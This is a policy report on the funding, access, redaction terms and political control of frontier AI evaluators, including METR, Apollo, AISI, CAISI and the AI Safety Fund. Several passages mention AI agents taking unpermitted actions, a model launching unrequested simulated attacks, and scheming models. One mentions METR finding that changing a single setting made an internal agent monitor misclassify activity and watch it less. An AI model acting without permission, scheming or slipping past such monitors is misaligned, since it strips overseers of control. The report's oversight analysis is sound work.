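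Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models operated. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

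These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers' reports. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company that decides for itself what is confidential can remove a great deal without rejecting a report.

On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, to let evaluators publish without long delays, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced an agreement with METR. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

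Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic is building three tiers of access for its evaluators:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
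| Second | More information | No approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute in public |
| Third | Close to what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier, while SecureBio is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Once the current review is finished, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish.

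One reasonable argument for restricting new evaluators at first is that they can misread an internal log, and a published error could mislead the public and embarrass everyone involved. But Anthropic could prevent most such errors by reading a draft and pointing out mistakes, which SecureBio already invites developers to do. The approval right also lets Anthropic block a report that contains no mistakes. Because Anthropic will both read the draft and decide whether to promote SecureBio, SecureBio has a reason to avoid a dispute over a harsh sentence, though there is no evidence that it has softened anything.

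Faculty, Accenture's AI business, depends on Anthropic in more ways than METR does. Anthropic pays Faculty and announced their partnership before the two had settled what Faculty could examine or how it would report. In a serious quarrel with Anthropic, METR would lose its access, while Faculty could lose both its access and its fee, and Accenture could lose its work promoting Anthropic's tools. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators are supposed to be independent of Anthropic, for example by holding no Anthropic shares and receiving no Anthropic funding. Faculty can meet that standard only if a fee for the work doesn't count as funding.

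Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face about making it an evaluator. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, one of Anthropic's evaluators could belong to a company that makes its own AI models.

Even with METR's stronger terms, the small size of the team is a problem. Anthropic likened the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks the comparison works against Anthropic because large banks get teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork.

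In METR's first embedded test, in March 2026, one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one of the flaws that METR found. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. An outsider without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would probably have missed this. The test suggests that a team of six can find serious faults, but if the team reports none in some part of the company, that doesn't show that the part is safe.

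### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

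Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it slowed down training. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

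OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since an employee can be wrong or can be talking about a system she doesn't work on. But embedded evaluators are useful partly because staff will tell them things that never reach a formal document. The rule effectively gives OpenAI the right to approve claims that exist only in conversation. Apollo can report a refusal, which helps if it can describe the subject clearly enough for readers to know what they are missing.

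Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

### Trade secrets

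Developers have a serious case for controlling some of what evaluators publish. Suppose an evaluator reports that a company halved the cost of training by changing one step, and names the step. A rival could use that to save a year of research. The company's shareholders would lose money. The public might be worse off too, because the evaluator would have sped up the development of the dangerous AI it worries about, leaving less time to make the next models safe.

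Evaluators can also leak secrets without publishing anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that they may overhear conversations or pick up tacit knowledge, such as how a company's engineers approach a difficult problem. They can't be made to forget what they learn, and they might later join a competitor. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one small organisation is learning the secrets of two rivals. It is also a target for theft. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

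Developers that volunteer also take risks that their competitors can avoid. An evaluator might discover that a safeguard the company had publicly praised had failed, and a court might later order the evaluator to hand over its notes. A company that had never admitted an evaluator would have no such notes. If companies are punished for this openness, fewer will volunteer.

The worry about people is easier to address. A developer can give evaluators company laptops, keep them away from unrelated work, screen the notes they take out, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. In the OpenAI monitoring test, staff accompanied the evaluators, whose devices never left the building. METR (2026) has six levels of confidentiality and restricts information about unreleased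 models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that, under strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to go straight to a competitor.

None of these measures requires a developer to control the report. But there are few qualified evaluators, and a waiting period would leave some of them idle or discourage them from taking the job. The companies have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR could comply by using separate teams, if it can hire enough people.

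Confidential information is harder to protect in the report itself, because the findings sometimes rest on it. METR ran into this problem in its investigation, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had access to internal test scores, measures of training efficiency and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. It saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months.

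METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's broad conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but METR was free to publish them and to say so. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

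Anthropic left some figures unredacted, including one showing that scores on its version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Readers can debate that number, even if they can't test the unreleased models behind it. They have much less basis for judging the finding about obstacles, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. METR said that its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it wasn't confident in its final view. Another team might well have reached a different conclusion from the same details, but no other team could see them.

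Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

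That is a plausible reason, and Anthropic did allow METR to publish an alarming conclusion. But because of the redactions, anyone who doubts the conclusion can say that METR hasn't shown its evidence, and METR can't answer in full. A redaction right can therefore weaken an unfavourable finding even when the developer uses it for the stated purpose.

McCandlish said that this investigation was separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators. The October agreement lets Anthropic remove only listed categories of information. These include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Whether METR could have published more under those terms depends on how broadly Anthropic reads them. METR can object in public, but nobody outside Anthropic can restore a passage that it removes.

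One remedy is to let somebody else read the full report in confidence. A second evaluator could check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion and publish only its answer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends taking serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body, and to government if other routes fail. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. The evaluators' open letter of September called for time limits on redactions. These would also help, because a valuable training method may be common knowledge a year later, but they would help less if the redacted text warned about the next 12 months.

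*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. It also mentions one way to reassure developers: exit clauses that would let them withdraw before publication. Such a clause would undo most of the benefit of a narrow redaction right, because a developer that disliked a draft could leave and the evaluator would have nothing to publish.

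### Objections to relying on donors

Critics of donor funding worry that evaluators will come to share the outlook of the small group of funders behind much of the field. METR says it wants to help the world avoid losing control of AI. Donors who share that fear are the most likely to support it. They can influence what gets studied without asking METR to change a result, by funding the questions that interest them and leaving others, such as bias or the effect of AI on jobs, to somebody else.

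If the donors' outlook were distorting METR's results, one would expect METR to exaggerate what AI can do. But in a randomised trial, METR found that experienced software developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. According to Mowshowitz, its researchers also hadn't expected the acceleration they later found at Anthropic. These examples make crude bias less likely. The complaint about which questions get funded remains, and METR can't resolve it alone because no evaluator can study everything. Support from general foundations such as Pew and Packard may help a little, but other evaluators with different donors would help more.

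Donors can also lose interest or lose their money, though METR's funding commitments give it time to find replacements. Alienating a donor may be less dangerous for METR than alienating a developer, because another foundation can replace the money, but only Anthropic can provide access to Anthropic's internal systems.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood took no fee from OpenAI for the investigation behind the Hugging Face report. But they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it.

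METR's caution may have been sensible. The public could learn more from a slightly gentler report that leads to five more investigations than from a blunt one that prevents them. But readers can't easily judge that tradeoff without seeing the sentences that METR softened or left out. METR could publish a list of the changes it made at a developer's request, in general terms where necessary, as it already does for redactions.

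Publicity gives METR some protection. Anthropic has announced the agreement and described its terms, so people would notice if it sent six researchers home after an unfavorable report. METR could say what had happened and continue to pay its staff.

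## Government institutes in Britain and the United States

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so no developer can close either one by refusing to pay it. But politicians set the institutes' budgets and can change their instructions. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

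### Legal basis, money and leadership

AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes. No Act of Parliament sets out its duties, so ministers can change them. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It grew out of the AI Safety Institute, which began with a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Congress hasn't written CAISI's responsibilities into law either.

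The British government has planned its funding further ahead. DSIT gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million in each of the next four years, a 9% cut followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy about what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27, and pay for AI researchers may well rise faster. Still, a manager at AISI can hire someone for a three-year project with some idea of where the salary will come from.

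CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. METR's donors promised about $71 million in six months, which would cover CAISI's regular allocation for seven years.

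AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026. CAISI has less than a third of AISI's total staff, but it has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

CAISI has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. A department official said it had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after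 three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

It is reasonable to object to putting a developer's recent employee in charge of testing that developer. The government could have addressed this with a waiting period for anyone who has worked at a frontier developer, or by keeping Burns out of decisions about his former employers. But Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. If that is right, future candidates would have to worry about which companies the White House likes, and might still worry about it once in the job.

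AISI has close ties to government too. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

### What happens if a developer refuses access

Both institutes test unreleased models by agreement with developers. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing those versions shows what a criminal could do with a model after getting past its filters or stealing it.

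NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The terms can therefore change with the secretary. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that, six days after the announcement, the link to it on the Commerce Department's website led to an error message. The text survives because NIST had also emailed it to subscribers, but the department did not explain why it took down its copy.

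A developer can legally refuse to sign an agreement with CAISI. CAISI can then test the public version after release, as it does with Chinese models that anyone can download. If the model is closed, CAISI has to test it with the safeguards on, after the developer has already decided to sell it.

The US government has other ways to put pressure on a developer. In 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A company might hesitate to turn away testers from the Commerce Department when the same department can block its product. But CAISI played only a small part in those decisions. It seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, and its results appear to have had little influence on the outcome. Cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders with access to the president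 had much more. Pressure of this kind might get CAISI access to a developer's models, but whether the developer is then penalized could depend more on its political connections than on what the tests found.

AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers but no direct regulatory powers to use against one that withdraws. Developers do benefit from cooperating, because AISI tests their safeguards for free and they would much rather learn of a vulnerability from a government tester than from a criminal. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Developers have less reason to welcome a finding that they can't fix before the launch date.

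### What the institutes have published

AISI has published results that are unfavourable to developers whose cooperation it needs. In August 2026 it released a report on actions that AI agents had taken without permission. In September it published findings on GPT-6 Astra, which had carried out attacks in simulation that nobody had asked for. The reports may also have been unwelcome to British ministers who want American AI companies to invest in the country.

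Findings that appear only in a developer's system card protect the public less, because readers can't check the developer's account unless the institute publishes its own.

CAISI has published assessments that include two of DeepSeek models and one of Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented a new executive order.

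The pause was only partial at first. In an assessment released on 17 July, NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had recently stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Late that month, CAISI's web page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment.

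CAISI's assessments of Chinese models are weak evidence that it could publish a bad result about an American one, because criticizing DeepSeek offends no American company and suits an administration that wants to beat China. A harsh report on OpenAI would be a much better test of CAISI's freedom.

Nobody has publicly identified a particular finding that the June order suppressed. The Associated Press doesn't name one, and neither does the Republican senator who asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Budd, 2026). But CAISI's own staff are the most likely to know of one. The two former officials who told the Associated Press about changes at CAISI insisted on anonymity to protect current employees, which suggests that speaking up would be risky for staff.

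### When secrecy is justified

Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret. If a tester finds that a model will help someone make a toxin more dangerous when the person splits the task into eight harmless-looking questions, publishing those questions would give readers the method. Even a table of the steps on which the model did well would show an attacker which steps no longer require an expert. A report on a hacking test could describe a flaw in software that hospitals still use.

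A government can usually protect such details and still tell the public the result. In the earlier example, a model completed 38 of 100 hacking exercises when its developer's limit was 30. An institute could publish the score, the test conditions and the fact that the model exceeded the limit, while withholding the working attacks.

A government institute could also delay publishing the details of a flaw it finds. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. The same practice would give an AI developer time to repair a safeguard, and a fixed deadline would keep the developer from putting off the repair indefinitely.

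An institute could put evidence that has to stay secret longer in a confidential annex. Readers with security clearance, such as a committee of legislators or the other country's institute, would read it and say publicly whether it supports the verdict.

Publishing a finding can sometimes be dangerous. If five models are on sale and a government announces that one of them is by far the best at planning a biological attack, it has told attackers which to use. The developer of a closed model can tighten its filters before the announcement. That won't work for a model people have already downloaded, because users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as NIST points out in its assessment of GLM-5.2. The institute might then have to say something vaguer, perhaps that several current models pose a serious risk. Few findings need this treatment. A report on censorship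 in a Chinese model, for example, probably wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

The June executive order gave an intelligence agency much of the control over this decision. Budd explains that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. If the government finds a problem in a developer's model, the developer might not learn of it and so could not fix it.

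The NSA knows far more about attacks on computer networks than CAISI does, and Budd supports its involvement. His case for publication also rests partly on security, because CAISI's public findings on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe software and open results help other researchers look for weaknesses. An intelligence chief deciding case by case will probably undervalue these benefits. People will blame him if he publishes something that helps an attacker, but hardly anyone will notice a company that stayed vulnerable because he published nothing. Requiring him to publish the verdict unless he explains in writing why he can't would at least make him consider both risks.

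### Political control

Both governments renamed their institutes and changed their focus in 2025. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In a Department of Commerce statement, he said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

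When a government drops a subject from its institute's work, the institute produces no findings on it, so the government has nothing to censor. Developers also tend to report little about bias and privacy, so someone else would have to study them. There is a reasonable case for a small institute to specialise in weapons and hacking, where it can use secret information that a university can't get. But that case would be more convincing if the specialists had chosen the focus and the governments had paid others to cover the rest.

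CAISI now also has conflicting duties. It leads unclassified evaluations of American models, and it is supposed to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. If CAISI found that a popular American model could easily be turned against its users, European regulators would want to cite its report in support of regulations that CAISI might then have to oppose.

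The long name in that title is CAISI's latest. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* notes that the order keeps the government's existing definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technology. The change did little harm to CAISI's testing, but it shows that a president can dictate even the words an agency uses in its reports.

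The White House has since become more involved in CAISI's daily work. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

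A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Supporters think the move could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The Anthropic episode partly supports this view, since CAISI had tested the model but the people deciding its fate apparently paid little attention. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that treating safety as a national security matter invites secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

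Both sides could be right, because CAISI's staff could gain private influence with the president without gaining permission to speak publicly, and the public would then learn nothing from them. Transformer considers AISI's ties to the prime minister and the intelligence services a strength, and AISI has continued to publish.

### What a law could protect

Neither institute has much legal protection against its own government.

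| Protection | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to publish | No | No |
| Term of office for its head set by law | No | No |
| Money planned for several years | £60 million a year to 2029/30 | No, apart from a two-year loan |
| Legal power to demand access to models | No | No |

Multi-year funding helps an institute survive but does less to protect its freedom to publish. Stopping CAISI's reports required no change to its budget. AISI's funding is also only a plan, which a new government could cancel. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, before the plan ends.

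A fixed term would help a director resist pressure if the law also limited the grounds for dismissal. Such a law might have protected Burns if he had taken office under it, but it couldn't have kept Fall from resigning, and it wouldn't help while the post is empty.

A legal duty to publish would have done the most to prevent what happened in June. A law could require the institute to publish its verdict on a model within, say, 60 days of the model's release. It could let officials withhold technical details for listed reasons, and require them to tell legislators whenever they withheld a verdict. An administration could still break the law or delay publication, but it would have to do so openly, and someone could take it to court.

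From what is known of its outline, the main proposal in Congress doesn't go that far. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, about a quarter of AISI's. A 16 June draft published by House Science Committee Republicans (2026) would require CAISI's director to work on threats such as jailbreaks and stolen models, and to set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers, so access would still depend on their consent. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license outside auditors. Congress would still have to approve the money in a separate vote, because authorisation only permits the spending.

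Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that the smaller bill would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, slightly better. It would also make CAISI harder to abolish. But an administration that wanted to keep CAISI quiet could comply with such a law by keeping the office open while leaving the director's post vacant and the reports unpublished.

OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want a competent public tester, and its support gives it no right to change CAISI's reports. But an institute that needs the largest developers it tests to lobby for its budget has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

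### Inspect

Inspect, AISI's program for running evaluations, is free and open source, so it may outlast any particular government's interest in AI. A researcher supplies a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a method for scoring the answers. The procedure might give the model tools, such as a web browser or a practice computer to break into. Inspect runs the test and logs what the model does at each step.

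The log is especially useful for testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had correctly booked a flight. An agent could pass that check after buying three wrong tickets and cancelling them at the customer's expense, but anyone reading the log would see the mistakes.

DSIT, which owns Inspect, calls it "an international reference point for AI evaluations". If ministers closed AISI, a university abroad could still use its copy of Inspect to run published tests and compare next year's models with this year's. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend public tools of this kind as part of a healthy market for evaluation.

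The university would still lack most of what AISI has, including the secret test questions and the secure facilities for dangerous experiments, and it would have to pay for its own computing. Developers signed their access agreements with the British government, so they would have no obligation to the university. AISI's experienced staff would probably take jobs elsewhere, many of them with the developers. Thurnherr and colleagues also want someone to broker relationships between outside evaluators and AI companies, which free software can't do.

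### Who runs the tests when governments share them

Governments can also share the work of evaluation, so that it doesn't all depend on one country's politics. Adan and colleagues studied three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not join the July test. In each test, the institutes that led it also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

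Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the third. Canada, like Kenya, has no documented run in any of the exercises. Canada is rich, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The published records don't show whether it wanted to run models and couldn't, or was content to translate and analyse.

The division of work may have affected the quality of the results. In the test of agents, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part. Kenya's staff knew Kiswahili well enough to spot a bad score, but they had to use scoring tools and rules that the lead institutes had set. Adan and colleagues say they can't show that this arrangement caused the errors.

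The table lists six of the twelve African projects in the study, which covers 2022 to 2025. One of the six is Kenya's part in the second joint test.

| Project | Who supplied the computing or paid for it | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|
| SAfriSenti | Universities' own hardware, plus some cloud services | High |
| Sunbird AI | A Hewlett Foundation grant | High |
| InkubaLM | Free credits from Microsoft | Partial |
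| IrokoBench | Five short-term sources | Partial |
| Uhura | Partly free credits from OpenAI | Partial |
| Joint test of languages | Singapore's institute | None |

Uhura, which tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, used credits from OpenAI. There is no sign that OpenAI interfered, but the team would have needed more credits, or money from another source, to repeat the test on the next model.

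The label "high" independence may be generous. Adan and colleagues count grant money as under the evaluator's control if the funder can't withdraw it during the grant period. By that measure Sunbird was free to work as it liked, but it could still have to stop when the grant ended. All twelve projects ran on temporary resources. Kenya's government institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, according to the public record, no computers of its own for testing.

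Some of the missing resources would be cheap. One of Sunbird's studies needed only about 20 hours on a powerful chip, and a Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card. African clinicians collected the scans, but researchers elsewhere designed the study and analyzed the data. The hospitals also lacked the specialists and the authority to run the study, so buying them a graphics card wouldn't have put them in charge.

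Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work, and have clear rights to publish. Singapore or Britain could offer Kenya these terms without spending much. If the test involved an unreleased model, they would need the developer's permission.

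## The AI Safety Fund and MLCommons: evaluation paid for by groups of companies

AI companies can also pay for evaluation through a consortium, a body that several of them fund and usually help to run. If five companies pay equal shares, one can leave without forcing the service to close, and each has four rivals watching for any attempt to bias a test in its favour. But all five benefit from a test they can all pass, and none has a commercial reason to defend a proposed test that would embarrass them all.

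### How five members might vote

Suppose five developers run an evaluation body with a budget of $10 million a year. The largest, A, pays $4 million and the others pay $1.5 million each. If votes are proportional to contributions, A has 40% of the votes and each of the others has 15%. A needs only one ally for a majority, while the other four can outvote it only if they all vote together. With one vote per member, A would need two allies.

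The members could instead give control to a board with five seats for themselves and six for outsiders, such as academic scientists. The table shows the case in which the outsiders oppose both proposals.

| Proposal | Votes by contribution | One vote per member | Board with six outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and one ally want to drop a test that only they fail | Passes, 55–45 | Fails, 2–3 | Fails, 2–9 |
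| All five members want to drop a test that they all fail | Passes, 100–0 | Passes, 5–0 | Fails, 5–6 |

Equal votes protect the smaller members from A, but they don't protect a test that every member dislikes. The outsiders have just enough votes to save such a test, so the members need to win over only one of them to drop it. That is easier if the members choose the outsiders and decide whether to reappoint them. With ten outsiders on the board, the members would need to win over three. It would be safer still for another body, such as a national academy of sciences, to appoint the outsiders.

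No voting rule stops A from leaving. If A left, the body would have to cut its budget by 40%, or the other four would have to raise their payments from $1.5 million to $2.5 million each. So A can lose a vote 2–9 and still get its way by hinting that it might not renew. Members could weaken that threat by paying several years in advance, and a compulsory fee would largely remove it.

### The AI Safety Fund

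The founding members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) put the initial commitment at over $10 million, from the four developers, the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and individual donors Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. Packard had not yet formally committed its share. The announcement didn't break down the total, so outsiders can't tell whether one company supplied most of it.

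The developers gave the money to an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute. It was to be advised by a committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience of making grants. The announcement did not specify how many seats the companies would have or whether Meridian could overrule the committee. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) says that Meridian also planned to draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian the fund's "independent administrator".

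Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The developers' industry body now runs a fund meant to support independent research on their models. The companies had relied on Meridian alone to keep them at a distance from the grants, and they didn't replace it when it closed, though there is no sign that they pushed it out.

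The fund was meant mainly to pay for new evaluations and new ways of red teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each, chosen from over 100 proposals. SecureBio got money to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that scheme, and Faculty is automating red teaming for biological risks.

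Within a year Apollo was working with OpenAI as an embedded evaluator, and Anthropic had taken on Faculty and SecureBio. A grant from a pooled fund is probably safer for an evaluator than a contract with the one developer it is testing. But these evaluators got their grants from a fund run by an association of the same companies that decide whether to admit them as evaluators.

The Forum calls the work independent research, but neither its description of the fund nor its announcement of the 2025 grants gives any terms for publication. Grantees might be free to publish whatever they find, or they might have to show the Forum a draft first. The Forum could clarify the terms by posting its standard grant agreement.

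The fund's founders expected more contributions after 2023, but any that came were probably small, because the Forum still describes it as a fund of over $10 million. CAISI gets about that much in a single year. The Forum plans to spend what remains on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", and it will presumably decide which bottlenecks are urgent.

Supporters of consortia often cite their speed, but the fund's record is mixed. It made its first grants six months after the announcement, faster than most legislatures could have. But it requested its next proposals in late 2024 and named the recipients more than a year after the first grants, with the change of administrator in between.

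### When the Forum's members call in outsiders

Grantees still need a developer's invitation to test an unreleased model, and the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessment describes when its members might offer one.

Some assessors verify a developer's own work. They might rerun its tests, check whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, or look for gaps in the reasoning from the results to a claim of safety. The report suggests rerunning a test when a model falls just below a danger threshold, because a small mistake could change the decision. Other assessors bring their own methods or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. A developer may also hire specialists, such as biologists, to design tests that its staff don't know how to write. These specialists add expertise but don't necessarily check the company's claims.

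Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. The report advises them to choose the timing and depth most likely to give a useful result, and suggests that a limited check may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold. But a developer usually relies on its own tests to judge how far the model is from a threshold. If those tests miss an ability, the developer will see little need to bring in an outside assessor who might have found it.

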